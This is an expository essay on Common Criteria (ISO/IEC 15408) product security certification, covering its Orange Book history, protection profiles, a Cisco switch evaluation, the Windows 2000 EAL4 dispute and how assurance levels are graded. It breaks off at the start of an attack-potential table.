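# Common Criteria security certification and what it suggests for internationally recognized AI testing

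## Why governments certify the security of products

The Common Criteria (CC) is an international standard, ISO/IEC 15408, for stating what security an IT product offers and checking whether it does. Vendors use it for smart-card chips, office printers, firewalls and databases. The official register, Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* (2024), lists Samsung chips, Microsoft's SQL Server 2022 and version 4.0 of Spain's electronic passport. In most member countries a government body backs the certificate, and the other members accept it up to a stated limit. These governments have worked since the early 1990s on making a test done in one country count in another, and anyone who wants the same for tests of AI systems faces the same problem.

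### The buyer's problem

A company buying a firewall can compare price, speed and features before paying, but it may learn only later, if ever, whether the firewall can withstand a competent attacker. The economist George Akerlof described the effect of this kind of uncertainty in 1970, using the example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a "lemon" will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars withdraw them and the quality on offer falls. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics*, described the same problem in software, where most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers earn nothing extra for strengthening their code. In a passage reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), they added that some evaluation schemes are so badly run that approved products are less secure than random ones.

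One remedy is certification, in which someone other than the seller inspects the product and publishes the result. Akerlof assumes, though, that the seller knows what the buyer does not. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) disputes this for security, arguing that sellers are just as ill-informed, and calls the result a market for silver bullets. It also cites a Forrester survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. It grants that these findings do not help decide between the two views. The survey covered companies that use security products, so it shows more about buyers than about sellers. The objection still matters for anyone designing a scheme, because if the vendor does not know how secure the product is, the evaluator has to find out, which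 is slower and more expensive than making the vendor disclose it.

### The Orange Book

The US government faced this problem as a buyer. In the late 1960s, its defence agencies wanted to keep classified information on shared computers whose users held different clearances, or none. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) describes what followed. He reviewed the Orange Book's criteria in draft and later led product security work at Microsoft.

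A Defense Department task force reported in 1970 that the technology of the day could not protect classified data from uncleared users on the same machine, and that commercial software was unlikely to do better. The department first responded by paying for secure systems of its own. In 1972, an expert panel proposed building them around a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every access to information, protects itself from tampering and is small enough to analyze completely. The panel estimated the cost of doing without such systems at $100 million a year. The Air Force's main attempt to build one ended in 1976 when its funding collapsed.

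Steve Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, then led a change in strategy. The government would publish criteria, and commercial vendors would build products to meet them and submit those products for evaluation. The Defense Department set up an evaluation centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981. In August 1983 it published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book.

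The book sorted products into seven classes. In the C classes, users decide who else may see their files (discretionary control). From B1 upwards, the system enforces labels such as "Secret", which users cannot override (mandatory control). The table combines Lipner's history with the requirements for the upper classes from *The Orange Book*, an online summary. The table's examples come from a public draft of May 1982 and a talk that month by the centre's deputy director, Roger Schell.

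| Class | Name | What it demanded | Example offered in 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | Nothing | Unevaluated products |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users control access to their own files | Mature commercial systems such as Unix |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Also auditing, and no leftover data from deleted files | RACF, ACF2 and Top Secret, add-ons for an IBM operating system |
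| B1 | Labeled security protection | Sensitivity labels on users' processes and on stored data | A modified version of Honeywell's GCOS 3 |
| B2 | Structured protection | Also a trusted path between user and system | Multics, as modified for the Pentagon |
| B3 | Security domains | Also access control lists | A version of Multics that nobody finished |
| A1 | Verified design | Also a formal specification of the design | KVM, KSOS and SCOMP, systems built with defence money |

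The final text omitted the examples, so the evaluators, who worked for the government and its research centres, had only the wording to go by. Some of their ratings soon surprised vendors. The 1982 draft had named IBM's RACF as a candidate for C2, but the evaluators rated it C1 in 1984. People at the time attributed this to RACF's failure to clear leftover data from deleted files. IBM's engineers had left out that control because they thought it would slow the system too much. RACF's competitor ACF2 had the control and received a C2 rating.

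Other disputes had no clear answer, such as whether the rules on access control covered the channels through which programs exchange messages, or the operators in the machine room. Evaluators and vendors argued such points in an online forum that gathered more than 2,500 entries. One entry, from March 1988, defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". By the mid-1980s evaluators were also insisting on extensive design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the book required very little design documentation for them. Vendors hired contractors to write these documents, which Lipner complains satisfied the evaluators but did nothing to guide the programmers.

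The Orange Book expected vendors to get a C2 rating quickly and then move up to higher ratings, but they did not move up. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had completed an evaluation at B2 or above. That year Digital Equipment cancelled its own high-security evaluation for lack of a market, since commercial customers had no use for mandatory controls.

The government responded by creating demand for products with lower ratings. A 1987 policy, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. According to Lipner's figures, two to four evaluations were completed each year up to 1991, then 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. Of the 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, 60 were at C2 or B1, and some of those were repeat evaluations of the same product. The purchasing rule did add products to the list, but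 two years late and mostly near the bottom of the scale.

Lipner judges that the book did more harm than good, mainly because it led researchers and vendors to pursue features that customers never used. But he grants that most major vendors sought C2 and that the features it required are now common. He leaves open whether the vendors would have added them anyway, and nothing in the record settles the question.

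### From several sets of criteria to one

The American centre accepted only American vendors, and other governments wrote their own criteria. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC) in 1991. ITSEC made a lasting change from the Orange Book by separating what a product does from how far a buyer can trust it to do so. Each Orange Book class fixed both, so a product that did not need secrecy labels could not rise above C2, however closely evaluators examined it. Under ITSEC, a vendor could state the product's functions and choose the depth of scrutiny separately.

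According to *CC:2022 is here*, by the testing laboratory atsec, the United States drafted new Federal Criteria in 1992 and Canada published its Trusted Computer Product Evaluation Criteria in 1993. The American draft introduced the protection profile, a reusable set of security requirements for one type of product.

Because of this variety, a company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through evaluation twice, once with the American centre and once in a European country. Governments also stood to gain from a merger, if only because buyers could then choose from other countries' lists as well as their own. The American programme completed just six evaluations in 1992.

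Governments began talks on a common scheme in the early 1990s and issued the first version of the Common Criteria in 1996. It became ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999 and replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC. The standard kept the protection profile from the American draft and ITSEC's separation of security functions from assurance, with seven evaluation assurance levels (EAL1 to EAL7) to grade the scrutiny. Lipner counted 17 countries that carried out evaluations under it in the mid-2010s and nine more that accepted the results. By August 2025 the recognition arrangement had 36 participants, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*.

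### Who does what

*Evaluation* is the examination of a product, by analysis and testing, against stated criteria. In *certification*, an independent body confirms that the evaluation is sound and issues a certificate. In Japan, third-party facilities evaluate products and the agency IPA confirms their results, as its *IT Security Evaluation and Certification* describes. *Accreditation* is formal recognition that a laboratory is competent to evaluate products. In the United States, a programme of the National Institute of Standards and Technology accredits laboratories, according to *MILS Security FAQs* (2007).

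*Assurance* is the ground for confidence that a product meets its security claims, not a measure of how many security features it has. The Fort Fox data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction, holds a certificate at EAL7 with additions. Microsoft's SQL Server 2022 does far more, but holds certificates at lower levels, EAL2 and EAL4 with additions. Evaluators can examine the diode's security claim thoroughly because it is small.

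A Common Criteria certification involves four parties. The vendor makes the product and usually also acts as sponsor, which means it commissions the evaluation. *Current certifications*, a list from the Swedish laboratory Combitech, shows OpenText and Kyocera each in both roles. The laboratory evaluates the product, a job the US government did itself under the earlier Orange Book. The certification body supervises the laboratory and signs the result. In the United States, that body is part of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA manages. The NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* lists the body's tasks as guiding the laboratories, validating their results and dealing with other countries' schemes. The process is meant to benefit the purchasing agency, which normally sees only the outcome.

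Fujifilm's Apeos C5240, an office printer and copier, has a Japanese certificate dated 14 May 2026 that runs to 14 May 2031, according to sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a research database built from the official portal. To get a certificate in Japan, a vendor writes a security target, which states what the vendor claims the product protects and against which threats, and applies to the national scheme. A laboratory examines the product and its documents against that target, raises problems for the vendor to fix, and reports to IPA, which reviews the report and decides whether to certify the product. Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* notes that any such certificate must be accompanied by the security target and a certification report that includes advice on using the product securely. The portal publishes both documents, so a purchasing agency in another country can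 look them up. One Japanese case recorded by sec-certs (2026) took a little under seven months, from application on 4 August 2025 to certification on 25 February 2026. That case concerned a protection profile, which is a document with no device to attack, and a product would ordinarily need more work.

### Where the demand comes from

Private customers had shown so little interest in the Orange Book's upper classes that governments came to rely on their own purchasing. The American rule began in 2000 as Policy No. 11 of a committee on securing national security systems, the government systems that handle intelligence, military and classified matters. From January 2001 agencies only had to prefer approved products. The preference became a requirement on 1 July 2002, as Route Fifty's *Uncle Sam gets tough on rule governing info assurance buys* (2002) reported.

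The committee's successor, the Committee on National Security Systems, revised the policy in June 2013, and it is now called CNSSP 11. It prefers layered solutions that combine two or more evaluated commercial products. According to NIAP (2023), a vendor satisfies the policy by having an accredited commercial laboratory evaluate the product against requirements specific to that technology. Certified products go onto the American and international lists, from which the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments may buy for their national security systems. NSA says the policy also governs products that the government develops itself. It adds that its customers increasingly want the latest commercial technology immediately, which is hard to reconcile with an evaluation that takes months.

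A rule of this kind gives vendors a reason to get onto the list but little reason to exceed its requirements. It also affects only vendors that sell to the agencies it covers. Demand can be low elsewhere. In Britain, for example, the National Cyber Security Centre stopped issuing certificates in October 2019. It cited limited demand from the British market and from developers, and a belief that evaluating individual products was becoming less important to overall security. Britain still recognizes certificates from other members.

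Buyers also have to do some checking. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* advises them to ask the vendor for a copy of the certificate and check it against the international list. It refers them to the security target and the certification report to find out what the laboratory evaluated.

### The current edition and the number of certificates

The recognition arrangement uses CC:2022, which its development board published on 14 November 2022. Common Criteria Portal's *Publications* lists five parts: the general model, the catalogue of security functions, the catalogue of assurance requirements, a framework for specifying evaluation methods, and ready-made packages of requirements. A companion volume describes the evaluators' method. Evaluations under the previous edition, version 3.1, had to start by 30 June 2024, but products may rely on protection profiles certified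 under it until the end of 2027. iTeh Standards' *Major Information Technology Standards for Security and Digital Product Passports* (2026) reported new ISO editions of parts 1 to 4 in May 2026, but Combitech's entries with 2026 numbers still name CC:2022.

The sec-certs database held 6,995 certificates in 2026, including expired ones. Certificates normally stay on the official list for five years and then move to an archive. In mid-2026, when the database had 6,935 entries, 2,160 of them were dated late June 2021 or later. Probably no more than about 2,200 certificates are therefore in force. The number may be much lower because recent American certificates last only two years, although extensions keep a few older certificates valid.

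## What a certificate covers: security targets, protection profiles and evaluated configurations

A Common Criteria certificate covers only what the vendor has claimed about the product in writing. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* for Cisco's Catalyst 9200 and 9200L switches, for example, applies "only to the specific version and release of the product in its evaluated configuration". It refers buyers to the security target for the security functions. atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) describes the target as the basis on which developer and evaluator agree the product's exact security properties and the exact scope of the evaluation. Certificates of the same kind can therefore cover very different security claims, depending on how the vendors wrote their targets.

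### How a vendor builds the claim

The vendor first defines the *target of evaluation*, the part of the product that the laboratory will examine. It can be a whole device, one program on a computer, or a chip with its software. The vendor has to identify the hardware models, software version and manuals that the target includes. Everything else belongs to the *operational environment*: the building, staff, network and any other machines that the product relies on.

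Next, the vendor describes the security problem in three lists. Threats are things an attacker might do. Organizational security policies are rules that a customer imposes whether or not an attack is likely, such as requiring a legal notice on the login screen. Assumptions are conditions about the environment that both the vendor and the laboratory take for granted. If a security target assumes honest administrators, a break-in by a dishonest administrator does not prove the target wrong.

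The vendor derives security objectives from these lists, which are short statements of what must happen to solve the problem. The product has to achieve some of these objectives and its environment the rest. If the vendor assumes the product is in a locked room, for instance, providing the lock becomes an objective for the environment, which in practice means the customer has to provide it.

An objective such as "keep out people who guess passwords" is too vague to test, so the vendor restates each product objective using the standard's catalogue of functional requirements. These have fixed wording, with blanks to fill in and options to choose from. FIA_AFL.1, for example, is a functional requirement (F) in the identification and authentication class (IA) and the authentication failures family (AFL). The vendor fills in how many failed attempts the product allows and what it does once that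 limit is reached. If the catalogue has nothing suitable, authors may write their own requirement and mark it as an extension (EXT). A second catalogue contains the assurance requirements, which set out what the laboratory must inspect and test.

The vendor also has to show what counters each threat and why each requirement is included. The laboratory evaluates the security target as well as the product, so a gap in the reasoning can delay a certificate even if the product works perfectly.

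One such chain appears in the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which replaced the Orange Book's class C2. The NSA started from a policy that the users of a system shall be accountable for their actions. This led to the objective that the system must record its users' security-relevant actions and present the records to authorized administrators. To meet this objective, the profile includes FAU_GEN.1, which covers generating audit records, and FAU_GEN.2, which ties each record to a user.

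### Protection profiles and kinds of conformance

If every vendor worked through these steps alone, two firewalls could hold certificates for claims with little in common. A protection profile covers these steps once for a whole type of product. It contains a security problem and a set of requirements but names no product, and each vendor then builds a security target from it. The testing company Applus+ Laboratories explains in *Common Criteria for Network Devices* that a developer can either decide the objectives and scope of the evaluation itself and pick an assurance level, or adopt a profile that fits the product. International working groups, which often include manufacturers and laboratories, write the profiles, and a certification body reviews and certifies them.

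When a vendor claims conformance to a profile, the profile specifies how closely the security target must follow it. Under *demonstrable* conformance, the vendor may use different requirements if it can argue that they solve the same problem at least as well. Under *strict* conformance, the target must contain everything in the profile but may add to it. Under *exact* conformance, the target must take all its requirements from the profile, though the profile may offer options.

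Suppose a profile requires a product to lock an account after several wrong passwords. With demonstrable conformance, a vendor could instead make the user wait longer after each wrong guess, and argue that this stops guessing just as well. With strict conformance, the product would need the lock, but the vendor could also claim the growing delay. With exact conformance, the vendor could claim only the lock, so the certificate would not cover the delay even if the product had it.

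atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) pairs exact conformance with a specification-based approach to evaluation. It pairs the strict and demonstrable kinds with an attack-based approach that uses the evaluation assurance levels. A target can claim exact conformance to only one profile or one "PP-Configuration", which is an approved combination of a base profile with add-on modules. The advantage for buyers is that all products under the same profile face the same core requirements, so laboratories can run the same tests on them. American policy has moved towards mandatory profiles of this type. The disadvantage is that a vendor with a better product cannot get credit for it.

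### From threat to test on a Cisco switch

Cisco's Catalyst 9200CX, 9500X and 9600X switches connect computers, printers and servers within a building or campus. They went through an American evaluation that ended in August 2025. Their security target (Cisco, 2025) is about 50 pages long. Cisco revised it five times between October 2024 and August 2025, partly in response to the tests and comments from NIAP, so the claim and the evaluation developed together.

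The boundary includes listed models of the three series, running version 17.15.01 of Cisco's IOS-XE software. The switches also need a server to store their logs, a certificate authority to confirm the identity of other devices, a workstation for remote administration and a console for local administration, all of which are outside the boundary. Cisco claims that the models differ only in ways that do not affect security, such as throughput and storage, but they use two families of processor and two software images.

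Cisco claims exact conformance to version 3.0e of the *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2023), written by the ND iTC, an international technical community with members from industry, government agencies, laboratories and universities. Cisco also claims conformance to a package of requirements for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. It copied the security problem word for word from these documents: eight threats, one policy (the login banner) and twelve assumptions, five of which concern only virtual or distributed devices. It also took 37 functional requirements from them, 16 of which extend the standard's catalogue, and filled in the blanks in their text.

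Even a profile this detailed needed interpretation. Cisco's security target lists 14 rulings that correct or clarify the profile and the package, including one on an ambiguity in the SSH tests. In the 1980s, evaluators debated such points in their online forum. Now the rulings are numbered and titled, and the vendor has to state which apply to its product.

One of the eight threats is that attackers compromise the switch's credentials, for example by exploiting a weak administrator password. A traditional security target would then state an objective for the product. The network device profile defines objectives only for the environment and goes straight from threats to requirements. Specialists call this form *direct rationale*, and it removes paperwork that mostly restated the threat.

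FIA_AFL.1 is the requirement that deals with password guessing. In Cisco's version, the administrator sets a limit of between 1 and 25 failed remote logins. When an account reaches the limit, the switch refuses remote password logins to it until a set time has passed or an administrator unblocks it. The switch must also log the event and where the attempts came from. Cisco then explains how the product does this. Because an attacker could lock out the real administrators by guessing, Cisco also instructs them to set up login with a cryptographic key, which the lockout does not affect.

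The test for the lockout requirement follows from its wording. A laboratory can enter wrong passwords until it reaches the limit and then enter the right one, which the switch should refuse until the lockout ends. In a companion document, ND iTC (2023) prescribes evaluation activities for the profile's requirements. Gossamer Security Solutions, a commercial laboratory in Maryland, ran the profile's tests. NIAP's *Validation Report Cisco Catalyst 9200CX/9500X/9600X Series Switches 17.15* (2025) concludes that the switches satisfy all the requirements in the target.

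The result is definite, but it covers only part of the threat. The switch lets an administrator set the minimum password length as low as one character, although Cisco recommends eight. The requirement allows this because the profile assumes that administrators can be trusted to choose strong passwords. The laboratory can establish that the lockout works, but not whether an attacker will guess the password within the permitted attempts, because that depends on the administrator.

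### What the boundary leaves out

The switches do far more than the 37 requirements cover. The table lists the main exclusions from the claim, according to Cisco's security target and NIAP's report.

| Outside the claim | What this means for the customer |
|---|---|
| Web interface for administration (HTTP and HTTPS) | Must stay off; administrators use SSH |
| SNMP, a protocol for monitoring and managing network devices | Must stay off; administrators use SSH |
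| MACsec, which encrypts traffic between neighbouring devices | Must stay off |
| Cryptography outside "FIPS mode", which allows only approved algorithms | FIPS mode must stay on |
| Routing protocols (OSPF, EIGRP, IS-IS and RIP) | Can run, but no requirement applies to them |
| Compilers and user applications | Must not be on the switch |
| Traffic that passes through the switch to other machines | Needs protection from something else |
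| Attackers with physical access | The customer has to keep them out |

The most surprising exclusion is passing traffic. A switch exists to carry other machines' traffic, but the profile offers no assurance that the switch protects that traffic. The profile covers data that starts or ends at the device, such as administrators' commands and logs, and leaves the rest to profiles for more specialized devices, such as firewalls. This division is reasonable, but few buyers would guess it from the words "certified switch".

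The MACsec entry shows that a certificate's coverage can depend on the model. In July 2025, the same laboratory finished evaluating the related Catalyst 9200 and 9200L switches, which run the same 17.15 release. NIAP (2025) reports that this evaluation included MACsec, under an additional module for the profile. An organization that bought both families and turned on MACsec everywhere would be using a certified function on the 9200 family but breaking the terms of the other family's certificate. Cisco states in its security target that MACsec must be off, without explaining the difference, and NIAP repeats the warning in its advice to customers.

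An administrator has to put the switch into its certified state by hand. Cisco's (2023) configuration guide for an earlier evaluation, of the 9200 and 9200L switches with version 17.9, is about 50 pages long, and its chapter on initial configuration has 23 numbered subsections. The administrator inspects the packaging for tampering, declines the automatic setup and types in the configuration. The software on a new switch may not be the validated version, so the administrator has to check it and perhaps download the validated one. Further steps cover FIPS mode, a password policy and encrypted connections to the log server. To produce all the required audit records, the administrator must also enter eight debugging commands and re-enter them every time the switch restarts.

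NIAP states that customers must follow the guidance if they want the configuration that the laboratory evaluated. Few probably do so for long. The web interface and SNMP are useful, particularly to an organization with hundreds of switches, and someone will eventually forget to enter the debugging commands after a restart. The profile also assumes that administrators install updates regularly, but NIAP's report doesn't apply to later versions. This is an inference from the effort involved and not a count of customers, because the certificate doesn't require them to report how they run the product.

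The excluded functions matter even to customers who never think about certification, because they are part of the same product. A flaw in the web interface could give an attacker control of a switch whose SSH login passed every test. Customers who had followed the guide and turned off the web interface would be safe from that flaw, but others would be exposed to it even though the switch is certified.

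### The Windows 2000 case

In 2002 people argued publicly about the gap between certified use and ordinary use. That October, Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received a certificate at EAL4. It promoted the result heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). The evaluation, which Microsoft sponsored, assessed Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one patch against the NSA's Controlled Access Protection Profile with some additions. The profile required only EAL3, a lower level than Microsoft achieved.

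The problem was that the NSA had written the profile for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. The NSA stated that the profile was not meant for protection against determined attacks by hostile and well-funded attackers. The profile also did not fully address malicious developers or administrators. It listed no threats. The NSA derived all the objectives from three policies in a Defense Department manual: only authorized users can access the system, they see only what they need to know, and they are accountable for what they do.

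The assumptions described a computer in a controlled building. Its administrators were competent and neither careless nor hostile, and its users cooperated in a "benign environment". Any system it communicated with was under the same management and security policy. Taken literally, that last condition rules out connecting the computer to the Internet. The profile descended from the C2 class of the 1980s, and its assumptions suit a shared machine of that period much better than a 2002 office computer with e-mail and a web browser.

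Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, made the mismatch widely known. He wrote in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that experts had long considered Windows insecure, and that there was now "a rigorous government certification confirming this". He summarized the profile's description of its users as advice: "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail". He added that customers should install software only if they completely trusted its developer. He thought this probably ruled out word processors, because Microsoft had accidentally shipped CDs containing viruses several times.

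Shapiro's main point was that an assurance level means nothing without the requirements the product was evaluated against. His example was a customer who needs software that always paints the screen black. A vendor could build software that very reliably paints it red and get it certified at EAL4. The certificate would be accurate even though the software would be useless to that customer. He therefore thought "CAPP/EAL4", with the profile's initials before the level, was the most accurate way to write Microsoft's result.

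Shapiro also criticized the assurance level, EAL4. He described it as a review of paperwork, like an audit in which the accountant checks that all the documents are there but never checks the numbers. He overstated the problem when he claimed that an EAL4 evaluation did not have to examine the software at all. Even the profile's assurance requirements, written for the lower EAL3, include functional testing by the developer, independent testing by the evaluator and a vulnerability analysis. His stronger argument was that deeper scrutiny would have changed little, because it would only have given customers more confidence that Windows met a weak set of requirements.

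Shapiro conceded that the profile was the most complete one then standardized for operating systems, and that this might have been the best Microsoft could do. He added that commercial Unix-like systems such as Linux were no better by this measure, though he considered them harder to penetrate. He also had a competing interest, because his laboratory was developing a research operating system, EROS, which he expected to reach EAL7 one day. His quotations from the profile are still accurate, and his argument about the requirements depends on them.

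Others questioned his reading at the time. On a cryptography mailing list, Hughes (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, pointed out that the same profile describes a "moderate level of risk" to the assets, which seemed inconsistent with a community free of hostile users. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, replied the next day that the word "moderate" was unfortunate. He argued that the people behind the Common Criteria had drifted into a kind of grade inflation because they worried that assurance would look impossibly difficult. He could not prove this motive. Whatever the reason, the profile described its own strength in two ways, and a marketing department could choose the more favorable one.

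The same issue arose again when later versions of Windows reached EAL4. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quoted the condition about networks under a single management and advised readers to keep such assumptions in mind. It added that the profile's many requirements on audit records, user authorization and documentation were probably not what people first imagine in a secure product.

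### Why a narrow claim pays

Microsoft used a profile that somebody else had written, so the Windows case is not an example of a vendor shrinking its own boundary. But vendors do have reasons to shrink it. Every function inside the boundary costs money, because the vendor has to describe it and the laboratory has to test it, and a function that fails delays the certificate. A vendor can avoid this expense and risk by leaving a function outside the boundary, and can still sell it as part of the product.

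Vendors would still have a reason to choose a wider evaluation boundary if buyers rewarded it, but most buyers see only the product's name and perhaps a level. A reader commenting on a TaoSecurity post quoted an advertisement in which the security vendor Secure Computing claimed the highest possible certification, "EAL4+", and described it as far stronger than other vendors' EAL4 ratings. The quoted sentence left out what the product had been certified to do. This repeats Akerlof's problem, since buyers who could not judge the product cannot easily judge its certificate either.

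A narrow boundary also protects the vendor later. If an attacker gets in through an excluded function, or a customer has not followed the configuration guide, the vendor can truthfully say that the evaluated product did not fail. This makes a certificate hard to discredit.

### How far the defence succeeds

The standard's defenders say that critics expect the wrong thing from a certificate. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that people misunderstand, and often overstate, what an assurance level means for a product's security. NIAP similarly notes in its report on the Cisco switches that all evaluations and products have limitations, and that this evaluation shows only that the evaluated configuration meets its security claims with a certain level of assurance. NIAP adds that the laboratory looked only for "obvious" vulnerabilities, meaning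 those that someone with little skill, knowledge or equipment could easily exploit.

The defence is right that only a bounded claim can be tested. A laboratory can confirm that a given switch locks an account after five wrong passwords, but not that the switch is secure in general, because there is no complete list of what attackers might try. Shapiro did not dispute this, and he himself advised buyers to compare their needs with written requirements. But the need for a boundary does not determine where it should go. The Cisco evaluation could have included MACsec, as the related evaluation did, and the result would have been just as testable.

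The limits of a certificate are public, but a motivated expert can use that information more easily than an ordinary buyer can. Shapiro built his case by quoting a document he found on the Common Criteria website. To understand the Cisco certificate, a purchasing officer would have to read NIAP's report, Cisco's security target and the configuration guide. NIAP draws attention to the exclusions, but its report refers readers to the profile for the assumptions instead of reproducing them. Cisco's target does include them. The buyer would still need a few days and some knowledge of networks to make use of these documents.

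The last argument is that shared profiles take the choice of scope away from the vendor. This had largely not happened by 2004, when Jarvis noted that profiles were optional and had not caught on as their designers had probably expected, because they demand much time and effort from independent groups. The network device profile is an improvement. Cisco could not drop the lockout for being inconvenient, or add an assumption that nobody guesses passwords. A vendor also cannot avoid the profile's requirements by combining it with a more lenient one, because the ND iTC's *Allowed-with list* for the current version allows conformance claims to other profiles only in a fixed set of approved combinations.

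Shared profiles also have limits. They set minimum requirements, and the ND iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (2025), the version now in force, describes its own as a minimal set for all network devices. Vendors choose whether to include optional modules such as MACsec. They also help write the rules, since the ND iTC's members come from certification bodies, laboratories and vendors. Vendors' expertise is necessary, but a requirement that most vendors could not meet is unlikely to be adopted.

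The more serious difficulty is that the Controlled Access profile was a shared profile too. A government agency with no product to sell wrote it, and Microsoft met all its requirements and went further. The certificate still did not fit the way people used Windows, because the profile was based on wrong assumptions about that use. A shared profile prevents vendors from choosing convenient assumptions, but one outdated assumption in it affects every product certified under it.

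The defence therefore rebuts the charge that certificates are meaningless and, where exact conformance applies, mostly rebuts the charge that vendors choose the requirements they are tested against. It does not resolve Shapiro's original complaint, because the scheme leaves the buyer to compare the assumptions behind the certificate with the place where the product will run, and the buyer is usually the person least able to do this. Writing "CAPP/EAL4" instead of "EAL4" would have been more honest, but it would have helped only customers who already knew what CAPP assumed.

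## How the depth of an evaluation is graded

The "EAL4" in Shapiro's label "CAPP/EAL4" indicates how closely the laboratory examined Windows 2000 against its requirements. Each of the seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) is a fixed set of evidence the vendor must supply and checks the evaluators must make. The standard's fifth part, Common Criteria (2022), presents the levels as a scale that balances assurance against the cost and feasibility of obtaining it.

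### What the evaluators examine

An ordinary product evaluation has six classes of work. Evaluators first check the security target (ASE), because unclear claims can't be tested. For development (ADV), they study the product's design, starting with its external interfaces and going down to source code at the higher levels. For guidance (AGD), they check whether the manuals would lead a customer to install and run the product securely. Life-cycle support (ALC) covers the vendor's organization, including how it tracks versions, protects its development site and delivers the product. For tests (ATE), evaluators review the vendor's test records and run their own tests. For vulnerability assessment (AVA), they look for ways to break the product and try them.

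Each class contains families, and each family contains numbered components that get stricter as the numbers rise. In the design family, for example, ADV_TDS.1 requires a basic description of the design, while ADV_TDS.3 requires one that goes down to individual modules. The table shows the main additions at each level, how many components the level contains, and the attacker the product must resist. The level names come from ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the final draft of the newest edition of the packages.

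| Level | Official name | Main additions | Components | Attacker to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Short security target, manuals, basic interface description, independent tests, search for publicly known flaws | 13 | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Full security target, basic design, vendor's test evidence, delivery procedures, vulnerability analysis | 19 | Basic |
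| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | More design detail, fuller test coverage, security of the development site | 22 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Source code or chip design data, module-level design, development tools, closer vulnerability analysis | 24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions, well-structured internals, tests of individual modules | 25 | Moderate |
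| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | Formal model of the security policy, stricter site security | 26 | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal design descriptions, fuller independent tests | 26 | High |

At EAL1, evaluators should be able to work without the vendor's help and at minimal cost. At EAL2, the vendor hands over design information and test results, but should not have to do more than good commercial practice requires. EAL4 is the lowest level at which evaluators see the source code. From EAL5, the vendor has to write parts of the design in a semi-formal notation, which is a restricted language with defined meanings, such as a state diagram. At the top of the scale, formal descriptions use mathematics so that evaluators can check a proof.

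The last column rises more slowly than the others. A vendor that moves from EAL1 to EAL3 supplies much more evidence, but its product still only has to resist a Basic attacker.

### What a level measures

A level measures how much evidence the evaluators examined. As Shapiro argued about Windows, a high level adds little if the security claim is weak. A product with an EAL2 certificate may be more secure than a rival with EAL4, because its vendor may have decided not to pay for the extra evaluation work.

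Whoever chooses the assurance requirements has to explain the choice, but the explanation gets little scrutiny. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) tells evaluators of add-on modules for protection profiles that "any explanation is correct, as long as it is coherent" and has no obvious inconsistencies. The explanation doesn't have to show that the level suits the danger the product will face.

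Even at the highest level, the vulnerability analysis does not cover weaknesses in a cryptographic algorithm itself, though evaluators do check that the vendor has implemented the algorithm correctly.

### The plus sign

Vendors can *augment* a level by adding a component that the package lacks or by replacing one with a stricter component from the same family. They advertise the result with a plus sign, as Secure Computing did with "EAL4+". They cannot remove anything from a level, and they cannot augment it if the security target claims exact conformance to a protection profile.

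The plus sign does not show what the vendor added. One vendor might add ALC_FLR, a common family of requirements for handling and fixing flaws that customers report. It is useful, but it does not make the evaluators attack the product any harder. Another vendor might replace the vulnerability analysis in EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, the strictest available, which raises the attack potential the product must resist from Enhanced-Basic to High. Both could print "EAL4+" on the box, so a buyer has to look up the added components in the security target to tell the two certificates apart.

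### How hard the evaluators look

AVA_VAN, the vulnerability analysis family, has five components. The evaluators' manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), describes how the search for vulnerabilities changes from one to the next. At AVA_VAN.1, evaluators survey publicly known vulnerabilities and test whether the product has them. At AVA_VAN.2, they also analyze the vendor's documents, without a fixed plan, using what they know of flaws in similar products. At AVA_VAN.3, they follow up areas of concern, such as an interface so complicated that it probably contains mistakes. At AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, they must work methodically, deciding in advance what evidence to examine and how.

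For the two lowest components, evaluators need only search security mailing lists and bulletins. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, they should also search conference proceedings and university theses.

Almost any product will fall to an attacker with unlimited time and money, so evaluators need a rule for deciding which successful attacks count. They use a score called *attack potential*, which is a simple sum:

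attack potential = elapsed time + expertise + knowledge of the product + window of opportunity + equipment

The table gives the points from CEM:2022, the edition the recognition arrangement uses. ISO/IEC published a newer edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, in May 2026.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
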